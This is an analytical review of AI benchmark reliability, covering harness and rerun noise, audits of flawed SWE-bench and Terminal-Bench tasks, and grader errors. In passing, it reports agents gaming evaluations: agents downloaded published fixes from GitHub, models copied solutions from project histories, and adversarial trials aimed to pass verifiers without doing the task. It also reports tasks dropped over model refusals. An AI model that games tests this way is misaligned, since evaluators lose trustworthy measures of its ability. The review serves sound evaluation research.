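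On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness made no more difference than rerunning the model in the same one. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, a new harness and an ordinary rerun each changed 13% of results at the median. The tasks that a model passed in only one harness also differed from run to run. Some pairs of model and harness were exceptions. The harness OpenCode was 14 points ahead of a rival with one model but 8 to 9 points behind with another, on a larger set of tasks. In the second case, the model's responses were sometimes cut off at a length limit and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared two harnesses for each of two models on 80 tasks and also found no clear average advantage.

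### A baseline for differences between models

If two models differ on about as many tasks as one model does when only its harness changes, that is weak evidence that their abilities differ. The table makes this comparison for AutoformBench and gives the chance of a split that uneven if neither side were better.

| Comparison | Only the first solves | Only the second solves | Chance of such a split |
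|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 with and without the textbook | 6 | 2 | 29% |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code and in the common harness | 20 | 13 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash | 28 | 6 | 0.02% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5, common harness | 70 or 71 | 0 or 1 | Practically zero |

Sol and Gemini differ on 34 tasks, almost the same number as Opus 5 does between two harnesses. Sol solved 28 of the 34 and Gemini solved six, a split far too uneven to be chance, so Sol is clearly stronger overall. Gemini's six successes are too few to suggest that it has a special strength, because Opus 5 solved 13 tasks in its weaker harness that it failed in its stronger one. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is much larger than any difference between runs of the same model in the table.

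Counting Opus 5's run in Claude Code would also change the category of at least 15 of the benchmark's hardest tasks. In the common harness, the models other than Astra solved only five tasks that Opus 5 missed, so at most five of Opus 5's 20 extra successes in Claude Code can be tasks that one of them had solved. The rest come from the 66 tasks that only Astra had solved and the 59 that no model had solved.

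Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before answering, can affect the number of tasks solved more than the harness does. At a lower setting, Sol dropped from 201 tasks to 114 and Gemini from 179 to 136. Opus 5 dropped only from 211 to 204, and Claude Fable 5 stayed at 181. Sol beats Fable 5 by 20 tasks in the main results but would trail it by 67 at the lower setting.

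### Correct runs and solved questions in Leipzig

The number of unsolved questions on a benchmark can fall quickly when researchers add both attempts and models, as *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) shows. In April and May 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with known answers, mostly at a workshop in Leipzig. The paper describes four stages of testing.

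| Stage | Date | Models | Attempts per question | Most solved by one model | Unsolved in this stage | Unsolved in any stage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 | 41 |
| 2 | May | 3 | 20 | 75 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | June | 2 | 3 | 88 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | September | 7, in 9 configurations | 1 | 91 | 4 | 1 |

The available tools also differed between stages. The models had neither web search nor code execution in Stage 1, but GPT-5.5 Pro had both in Stage 3, as did nearly every model in Stage 4.

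The largest drop in unsolved questions, from 41 to 16, came in Stage 2, which used no new models. Its three models had all taken part in Stage 1, and in Stage 2 they had 20 attempts each. In Stage 3, two models that spend longer on each answer solved 14 of the remaining 16. Stage 4 did add new models, but only two questions were left for them to try, and they solved one.

Stump and colleagues call a single attempt with the right answer a correct run, and they call a question solved if it has at least one correct run.

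| Model | Correct runs out of 2,000 | Solved questions | Correct in 1 to 4 of 20 runs | Correct in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,043 | 75 | 12 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 406 | 40 | 12 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 294 | 44 | 20 | 1 |

Opus 4.7 solved more questions than Gemini but had fewer correct runs, because it solved many of them only rarely. Of the 44 questions it solved, it got 19 right in only one to three runs. With only one run of each model, most of those 19 would probably count as failures for Opus 4.7, and any it did solve could easily look like a special strength.

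All three models also did better in an average run of Stage 2 than in Stage 1. GPT-5.5 went from 44 to 52, Gemini from 15 to 20, and Opus 4.7 from 13 to 15. One likely reason is that the organisers accepted a question only if at most three of the five Stage 1 models answered it correctly, and many contributors revised their questions after seeing the models' replies. This favours questions that the models got wrong by chance, so their scores should rise when they try again. Differences in setup between the stages may also have contributed.

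More attempts can make up for a weaker model. The older models in Stage 2 had already solved two of the four questions that no model solved in Stage 4.

No question in Stage 4 had exactly one solver among the nine configurations. Five of the nine were OpenAI models, including two that ran in both a standard and a Pro mode, so a question that one of them could solve was likely to have a second solver. The two modes of GPT-6 Astra differed on nine questions, six in favour of the standard mode and three in favour of Pro. Two different models, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, differed on eight, four in favour of each.

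### Causes that survive a rerun

Repeated runs can identify lucky successes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, in different setups, on the 48 hardest problems of FrontierMath. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each run. Four were the same in both, including one that no other model had solved. A rare fluke would be unlikely to happen twice, so this success is better evidence of ability than a success in the usual single run. By contrast, when Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten more times on the same set, it solved a problem that no model had solved before, but in only one of the ten runs.

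A model can solve a problem repeatedly for reasons other than ability. In early tests by Liu and Han, DeepSeek and Qwen agents with web access downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. An agent that downloads the fix once can do so again in every rerun. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

Tools and budgets also have the same effect in every run. In the Leipzig tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with code execution and 68 without it. Without code execution, it often used up its token budget on repeated web searches. Its reasoning effort was also slightly lower in those tests, so the gap isn't due to code execution alone. The Leipzig questions, though not their answers, had also been public since June, before any Stage 4 model was released, and Stump and colleagues say this exposure may already have affected the results.

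Reruns also don't show why a model keeps failing a problem, and the cause may be a wrong answer key. During the second and third stages, the Leipzig contributors corrected four answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports faults in two problems that GPT-5.2 Pro had in fact solved. For its 70% estimate, Epoch AI had assumed that 10% of the problems were faulty, which it considered cautious. According to Stump and colleagues, a 2026 review found errors in 42% of the 350 problems across all four tiers.

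## Audits of coding tasks that models fail

Researchers have looked for defective items most thoroughly in SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real software fixes. They have found that the verifier sometimes rejects a correct solution (a false failure), which can keep an item unsolved, and sometimes accepts a wrong one (a false pass), which can make an unsolved item appear to have been solved by a single model.

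### How SWE-bench tasks are built and graded

Each task in the original SWE-bench starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The project's developers have already resolved the issue through a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that includes new or modified tests.

The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. After the model edits the code, the harness runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes with the developers' fix, so it checks whether the model has solved the problem. The second group passes both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the model has broken anything else. The model's edited code has to pass every test in both groups.

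The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, often after a discussion that the model never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that the library ignores an option called "copy". The developers decided to retire the option, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they agreed on. The issue doesn't mention this warning, so a model would have to guess that it was needed and how to word it.

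To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task separately, and OpenAI excluded it if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the review had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

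Some of the removed tasks were solvable. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 31.7% of tasks that passed the review, those tasks account for 10.5 of the 16 percentage points it scored on the full benchmark. The other 5.5 points must come from the removed tasks, of which it solved roughly 8% (5.5/68.3). OpenAI said at the time that its filter was probably too strict.

### Epoch AI's audit of unsolved tasks

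Even after this screening, some of the 500 tasks were faulty. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid, because the issue was unclear or the tests were too restrictive. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 tasks would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark.

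They then assumed the same rate for tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved, which raised the total to 10%. They estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were invalid.

If the sample of 40 was random, the 95% interval for the share of invalid tasks among the 85 is about 24% to 46%, or 4% to 8% of the benchmark. Extending the estimate to tasks with one or two solvers is more doubtful, because a success shows that the tests accept at least one solution a model can find. We would therefore expect fewer invalid tasks there than among those that no model solved.

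The result also depends on what counts as invalid. Brand and Denain deliberately applied a strict standard, and they say that a looser one would put the figure closer to 5%. For example, they counted a task as invalid because the issue described a bug with negative hours while the tests also checked negative minutes, though a careful programmer might well have fixed both.

### OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks

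Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

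The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). They thought these flaws made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or human.

| Main flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require unstated implementation details | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check features the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| No material flaw found | 56 | 40.6% |

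A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has the first kind of flaw. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of a codebase, and the task is to make that program use type hints, the notes that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The diagram should show "a : String" where the code declares that *a* is a string. The developers' solution happened to include a new function called get_annotation, and their test file imports that function by name. If a model's solution has no function of that name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file, so the model fails even if its diagrams are correct.

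A task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has tests that check more than its description asks for. The function nthroot_mod looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. With a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, one answer is x = 0, because 289 is 17 × 17 and leaves no remainder. The function missed this answer, and the task description asks only for a fix to that problem. But the original pull request fixed three separate issues, and the tests cover all three. According to OpenAI, models often made the requested fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

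All 82 flawed tasks had passed the 2024 screening, which excluded any task that drew a single serious complaint. The three reviewers of each task had therefore either missed its flaw or considered it minor. The later reviewers may have been too strict in some cases, since GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible.

### Estimating the rate for the whole benchmark

If the reviewers were right about the 82 tasks, at least 16.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. This is a minimum because they didn't examine 362 of the tasks. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

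The 59.4% rate can't be applied to all 500 tasks. That would imply 297 flawed tasks and only 203 sound ones, although the leading systems were passing about 400. The rate is high because OpenAI chose tasks that models failed. Models tend to fail tasks whose tests reject correct work, so such tasks are far more common among failures than in the whole benchmark.

The size of this effect depends on the model. Suppose that exactly 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed and that every model fails all of them. Each model also fails some of the 418 sound tasks, but stronger models fail fewer of them.

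| Share of sound tasks the model fails | Sound tasks failed | Flawed tasks failed | Flawed share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 209 | 82 | 28% |
| 13% (as in OpenAI's sample) | 56 | 82 | 59% |
| 5% | 21 | 82 | 80% |
| 1% | 4 | 82 | 95% |

Every row describes the same benchmark, but an auditor who examined the tasks a weak model failed would report that 28% were flawed, while one who examined the tasks a very strong model failed would report 95%. For the same reason, the unsolved items on an ageing benchmark are increasingly likely to be defective, as models gradually solve the sound ones.

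*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies, including OpenAI's, of how researchers decide whether a code change is correct. It concludes that a sample of failed tasks can show how evaluations go wrong, but that estimating how often they go wrong requires a representative sample.

Selection does not explain all of the difference between the two audits. Brand and Denain's upper estimate of 10% implies about 50 invalid tasks among the roughly 140 that at most two of five submissions had solved. OpenAI reviewed almost the same number of tasks but found 82 flawed. The two sets contain different tasks, and the auditors used different criteria. OpenAI also had at least six engineers read each task, which may have turned up more problems.

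### The sequel on SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The data company Scale AI developed SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Each task comes with written requirements, which should reduce the need to guess. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

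OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of the new benchmark.

1. An automated filter looked at the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each of these several times. They could run the tests and explore the code. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision, which left 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
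3. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

OpenAI concluded in a post that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post to 8 July 2026. The broken-task figures are shares of all 731 tasks, so they avoid the problem with the 59.4% rate. They could still be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks as closely.

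The engineers and the agents often disagreed about what was wrong. Their categories overlapped in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often reported several faults in one task. The two reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could look at the automated analysis after forming their own opinion and before choosing a label.

Many of the "broken" tasks could still be passed. A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but the engineers left only 482 tasks that they had not called broken, so at least 105 passes must have been on broken tasks. Weak tests explain some of these passes. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, weak tests were the fault the engineers chose most often. Even if all 69 were passed, at least 36 passes were on tasks whose main fault should have made them harder to pass.

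Models could have passed these tasks by guessing the missing details or recalling a fix they had already seen. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### Repairing the tasks and testing again

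Repairing a task and running the models again tests an audit's explanation of why models fail it. Researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI did this in October 2026 for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). They repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642.

Two kinds of AI-assisted audit first screened the tasks. One compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, and flagged 161 tasks. The other examined failed runs by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to see whether the model or the task was at fault. It flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first audit had missed. Then 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the 200 flagged tasks.

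When an engineer changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text alone. The team kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests. They did not alter tests to match the instructions, because that would have changed what the benchmark measures.

The table counts each of the 480 tasks once, by the defect that its main change addressed or the reason for its removal.

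| Defect | Effect on grading | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading setup or environment | Correct work fails | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something unstated | Correct work fails | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Correct work fails | 10 | 5 |
| Tests are insufficient | Incomplete work can pass | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
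| Miscellaneous | Varies | 15 | 6 |

The strongest evidence that defects caused the failures comes from 27 tasks whose instructions were repaired. Of these, 18 had not been solved by any configuration tested on the old version. After the repairs, all the frontier systems solved 15. One task asks for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. The original instructions said to use the folder's name if an application's name was unreadable, so models reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". Once the instructions said to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems shown in the paper's example passed.

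Other repairs changed the grade without changing what the model had to do. In one project, every correct solution had to update a settings file. The hidden tests included their own edit to that file, and the old verifier could not apply it on top of the model's version. This kind of conflict caused 44 failed runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 on the old version and none on the new one.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four, and the weakest of 11 systems scored 87.2%. Each task was solved by at least one frontier model. Dan and colleagues also selected 51 tasks that several model families had trouble with, and scores on those ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%.

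Repaired or removed tasks make up 66% of the original benchmark, but far fewer were impossible. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to files used in grading. Many of these changes limited the verifier to the few tests it needed. It had been running a project's entire test suite, which sometimes caused crashes and timeouts. The old version's 80.3% pass rate shows that models could often pass such tasks anyway.

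The 99.4% score also makes Opus 5 look slightly better than it should, because the auditors had searched that model's failures for defects. They were less likely to notice a task that unfairly rejected only the solutions of a model whose failures they hadn't searched. The team also removed the tasks it couldn't repair, so the new version can't show whether models would have solved sound versions of them.

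### Weak tests and false passes

The table above shows 403 defects that make correct work fail and 56 that make a task too easy or let incomplete work pass. Part of this imbalance may come from how auditors search, since a false failure leaves a failed run to investigate, while a false pass looks like any other success. One removed task asked for a new caching layer, but its tests covered only what should happen when something goes wrong, so a function that always returned "false" would have passed.

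In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified to find false passes. They had a language model write tests for code that the existing tests did not reach. They then had it write plausible but wrong solutions that passed all the tests, and used those solutions to create tests that would reject them.

In one Django task, the model has to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original tests used only a text password. The new tests also used other types of values, such as a number, and caught 25 solutions that didn't convert the password to text.

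The stricter tests rejected 19.8% of the solutions that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). The top system fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place.

A rejected solution may still be correct, because tests written with the developers' solution at hand may require behaviour that only that solution has. Wu and colleagues report that SWE-ABS had added tests of this kind to 53 of the 500 tasks, and that these were fixed or deleted before its main evaluation.

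Even people can find it hard to tell whether a solution is wrong. Wu and colleagues also describe PatchDiff, a study of 877 solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Running all of each project's tests, not just those the benchmark uses, showed that 68 were wrong. An automated comparison with the developers' solutions found suspicious differences in 260. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

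An audit that looks only at failures can only raise scores. If a system had failed all 82 of OpenAI's flawed tasks solely because of their flaws, correcting them would add 16.4 points to its score. The stricter tests lowered the top system's score by 16.6 points, or 83 tasks. These corrections come from separate studies and nobody has applied both to one system, but they would roughly cancel out. A model's total score can therefore be about right even if many of its individual results are wrong. Errors on different tasks can't offset each other in a solve count, because each count depends on the grading of a single item.

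### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

Human review is too slow and expensive for most benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, May 2026) describes an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 that checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, at an average cost of about $0.60 per task. The agent read the instructions, the reference answer and the grading code. Its main test for a defect was whether, if five competent developers were given the instructions, most would produce something the tests reject. A task that is clear but very hard should not count as defective.

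The agent reported major issues in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but over 41% in medicine and in AI safety, where grading is often more complicated. One faulty item is about the kind of place Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* was made for. He painted it for a convent in Florence, but the answer key lists "royal palace" as correct and "religious institution" as wrong.

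The audit was not limited to tasks that models had failed, so its 25.7% does not have the selection bias of OpenAI's 59.4%. However, it depends on the agent's accuracy. Wang and colleagues checked 56 of the agent's major findings by hand. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly with 91%. If only 73% of the affected tasks are really defective, the share falls to about 19%, not counting defects the agent missed. In a separate check, the agent found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had corrected on their own.

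On the SWE-bench family, the agent found much less than OpenAI's reviewers did.

| Benchmark | Major issues found by the agent | Flawed tasks found by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 21 of 500 (4.2%) | At least 82 of 500 (16.4%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 85 of 731 (11.6%) | 200 to 249 of 731 (27.4% to 34.1%) |

It did flag both the Pylint and SymPy tasks that OpenAI used as examples. But OpenAI's reviewers examined fewer tasks and spent longer on each, and on SWE-Bench Pro they could see where models' attempts had gone wrong. When Wang and colleagues gave records of such attempts on eight benchmarks to their own agent, it reported more major issues. Without the records, it had rated an average of only 53% of these issues as major.

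AI auditors also report faults that aren't there. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, the engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks. In 26 of those cases, the auditor had claimed that the instructions gave away the solution.

### Graders and harder problems

Grading errors matter most for items that few models solve. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of correct answers, each independently. If only one model solves an item, there is a 10% chance that the item looks unsolved. If five models solve it, the chance is 1 in 100,000.

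Graders may also make more mistakes on hard problems. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, studied Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition math problems. To create a revised version, Omni-MATH-2, a mathematician read all the problems twice, edited 647 (14.6%) and set aside 247 that the usual grading could not handle, such as requests for a proof.

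They then had two AI judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, grade five models' answers to the other 4,181 problems. The benchmark's creators had trained Omni-Judge for this purpose. The judges disagreed most on the hardest problems. For Gemini 3 Pro, Omni-Judge's score was 3.3 points below GPT-5 mini's on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12 points below on the hardest quarter. The choice of judge also changed which model came first.

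Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements between Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini over GPT-5's answers. In 14 cases, the problem or its reference answer was flawed, although the benchmark had just been cleaned. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining disagreements, mostly because it treated equal expressions as different. The mathematicians did not check answers on which the judges agreed, so this result doesn't show how accurate GPT-5 mini was overall.

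One of the faulty problems asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 9² + 2² = 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave a general formula that covers every pair. GPT-5 mini, which was instructed to trust the reference answer, marked the formula wrong. Omni-Judge marked it correct, but for the wrong reasons.

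## Why 125 Terminal-Bench tasks were never passed

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines why no agent had honestly passed 125 of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark whose tasks agents carry out through a computer's command line. Contributors submit each task as a pull request, and reviewers test it on AI agents before accepting or rejecting it. The paper uses the records of this process, which go back to each task's first submission. The SWE-bench auditors, by contrast, started from finished tasks and had to work out afterwards why models failed them.

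### The production record and its controls

The study, from September 2026, uses a frozen copy of the production record for Terminal-Bench 3. It covers 1,081 pull requests, 639 tasks with results and 28,801 trials, at a logged cost of $105,933. The first release of Terminal-Bench 3.0 had only 74 tasks, so it left out most of the 639, including at least 51 of the 125 that were never passed. Ivan Bercovich, who co-wrote the study, is a senior reviewer for Terminal-Bench, so this is not an outside audit.

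| Kind of run | Runs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trial | 21,219 | Can an agent do the task? |
| Adversarial trial | 4,668 | Can an agent get a pass without doing the task? |
| Reference solution | 1,605 | Does the verifier accept the author's own answer? |
| Empty solution | 1,309 | Does the verifier reject doing nothing? |

An honest pass is a pass in an ordinary trial. The other runs are controls, and each has limits. A verifier that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct answers. A failure by the empty solution rules out only the simplest way of passing without doing the work. In the adversarial trials, agents were instructed to pass by any available route, which tests for less obvious weaknesses.

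### Sorting the tasks

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues put each of the 125 tasks into the first category whose condition it met.

1. **The reference solution fails (14 tasks).** The solution, the verifier or another part of the task needs repair before anyone can interpret the agents' failures.
2. **Infrastructure failures make up at least half of the failed ordinary trials (8 tasks).** These tasks need a working environment before their results can count as evidence about ability.
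3. **There is strict evidence that an agent can pass without doing the task (4 tasks).** The researchers required a saved output that defeats the intended check. A suspicious gap in scores was not enough.
4. **At least one run of the reference solution is on record, and every such run passes (78 tasks).** The study calls these "certified-unsolved candidates".
5. **None of the above (21 tasks).** The record doesn't show whether these tasks are solvable.

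A task can score 0% because agents fail it or because infrastructure failures stop the attempts early. On iron-codex, agents failed all 33 trials, although the reference solution passes and infrastructure failures were not the main cause. The median failed attempt produced 275,373 tokens of output, so the agents did a lot of work before failing. By the bound for repeated failures, their average pass rate on this task is probably below about 9%. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done anything substantial, so these attempts can't be used to estimate the pass rate.

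### The evidence behind the certified tasks

The study presents its certification as a series of requirements, each added to the ones before.

| Requirement | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| No honest pass | 125 |
| At least one passing run of the reference solution | 85 |
| Infrastructure failures are less than half of ordinary failures | 79 |
| No strict evidence of a pass without doing the task | 78 |
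| At least two runs of the reference solution | 25 |

Requiring a passing run of the reference solution removes 40 tasks, and the next two requirements together remove only seven more. The figures imply that the 21 undetermined tasks have no passing reference run on record, which may only mean that nobody ran the solution. So 26 of the 125 tasks (21%) have an identified defect. The share would be 38% if all the undetermined tasks turned out to be defective too.

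The last requirement cuts the certified group by two thirds, because 53 of the 78 tasks have only one recorded run of the reference solution. A solution that fails half the time can still pass a single run. In Snorkel AI's post *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, another of the benchmark's reviewers, describes running reference solutions in parallel and back to back, which exposed failures that a single clean run would miss.

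Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also checked how stable their judgements were. An automated panel of judges was unanimous on 48 of 53 contested trials, but its majority verdict matched human labels on only 41 of 53. If these are the same trials, the panel unanimously disagreed with the human label at least seven times, so its consistency overstates its accuracy. An attempt to overturn twelve selected labels overturned none of them. Moving the infrastructure threshold to nearby values changed the category of only one to three tasks.

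### What a working reference solution leaves open

A reference solution can pass tests that require something the instructions leave out, because its author can know what the tests check. The Pylint task in OpenAI's audit required a function with an unstated name, so it could count as certified unsolved under this rule if no model guessed the name.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the benchmark, had tasks with this kind of fault. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of 28 of its 89 tasks. Three of the 28 had a 0% pass rate across all the agents tested, and agents passed all three after the repairs.

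| Task | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Parts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| sam-cell-seg | 0% | 53.3% | Instructions and tests |
| install-windows-3.11 | 0% | 23.3% | Instructions and tests |
| filter-js-from-html | 0% | 6.7% | Instructions, time limit and memory |

All three tasks had instructions that did not match their tests. None of the repairs changed the reference solution, so running it would probably not have revealed the mismatch.

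Such faults can also produce tasks that only one model passes. The pass rate on a fourth task, polyglot-c-py, rose from 5% to 80% after a change to the tests alone. Before the change, the tests rejected most correct work, so one lucky pass could have made a model appear to have a rare ability.

Terminal-Bench 3 had similar faults despite more thorough checks. Bauer found that a few of the hardest released tasks were unsolvable as written, although all had passed the benchmark's quality checks, including the reference and empty controls. Either the instructions didn't match the verifier, or the time limit was too short for the work that the reference solution assumed. Bauer's post doesn't give the number of unsolvable tasks, so we can't determine from it how many of the 78 certified tasks have the same problem.

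Time limits also affect tasks without flaws. On the repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2, more than half of all failed trials ended in a timeout. Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, which closed most of a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4. A task that no agent finishes in time may therefore need a faster agent rather than a more capable one.

Models may also refuse a task. Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, dropped two tasks because of refusals. The sorting rule has no category for refusals, so a task that every model refused would count as certified unsolved if its reference solution worked.

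Even when a task is sound and allows enough time, agents may fail before reaching the part meant to be hard. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found that some agents spent most of their time on setup or on installing the software a task depends on. The researchers checked the records of attempts separately for this problem, and left a task unresolved when they couldn't tell where the agents had failed.

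To help distinguish tasks that are hard from tasks that lack necessary context, they propose giving agents progressively larger hints, written in advance, while keeping the model, harness, budget and everything else fixed. If a small hint is enough for an agent to succeed, the task probably left out necessary context. If agents need a lot of guidance, the difficulty is more likely to be real. Nobody has yet run this experiment on the 78 tasks.

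### The 555 rejected submissions

The record also contains 555 pull requests that closed without being merged. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues used a language model to read the review discussions and assign each pull request a main reason for rejection. The most common reason was that the task was too easy. The table gives the study's mean honest pass rate for each reason.

| Main reason for rejection | Mean pass rate |
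|---|---|
| Verifier too closely fitted to one solution, or task too hard | 10% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instructions | 17% |
| Broken or unpredictable task | 18% |
| Verifier open to passes without doing the task | 41% |
| Poor quality or faulty metadata | 45% |
| Not difficult enough | 64% |

Pass rates identify easy tasks fairly well, but they don't separate hard tasks from defective ones. On the 74 tasks in the first release of Terminal-Bench 3.0, the eight models on the launch leaderboard had an average pass rate of about 20%. Pass rates were similar on submissions rejected as ambiguous (17%) or broken (18%). This comparison is rough because different models may have attempted the rejected tasks.

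Agents had tried 349 of the rejected submissions. About 42% of these had pass rates of 20% or less, and about 31% had rates above 50%. A benchmark that accepted tasks simply because agents failed them would have included many that reviewers rejected. The reasons for rejection are less certain than the pass rates, because the language model read each discussion once and could choose only one main reason, even when a task had several faults.

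### The cost of the cheapest success

For tasks with at least one honest pass, the study also measures difficulty by the fewest output tokens used in a successful trial. It compares 217 tasks that agents rarely passed with 129 that they passed more often, leaving out tasks with doubtful verifiers. The median was 24,829 tokens for the rarely passed tasks and 12,388 for the others.

The study summarises the difference as an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.750, with a 95% interval from 0.700 to 0.801. If we pick one task at random from each group, the cheapest success on the rarely passed task costs more than the cheapest success on the other task 75% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the measure didn't separate the groups.

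However, the measure is biased toward this result, because tasks that agents pass more often have more successes to take the cheapest from. Suppose one task has 15 successes and another has five, and the costs of all 20 are independent draws from the same distribution. The cheapest of the 20 then belongs to the first task 75% of the time, which would produce an AUC of 0.750 even though a success costs the same on average for both. Real tasks differ in size, which would weaken this effect, but the published comparison doesn't separate the effect from difficulty. Using one randomly chosen success per task would avoid the problem.

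Lue Chee Lip and colleagues call their result observational. Token counts also depend on a model's wordiness, tools, harness and budget. The measure can't be calculated for the 125 tasks because it requires at least one success.

### What to report about an unsolved task

The study recommends that benchmark developers publish evidence about each hard task along with its pass rate. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a longer checklist for AI agent benchmarks, with many of the same controls.

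| Evidence | Lue Chee Lip and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Report whether it passes | Provide one that runs automatically |
| Empty solution | Report whether it fails | Report scores for trivial agents |
| Environment | Report whether agents can reach it and the tools they need | Specify versions, manage access limits and clear old data |
| Verifier | Check its integrity separately from the scores | Apply checks suited to each grading method |
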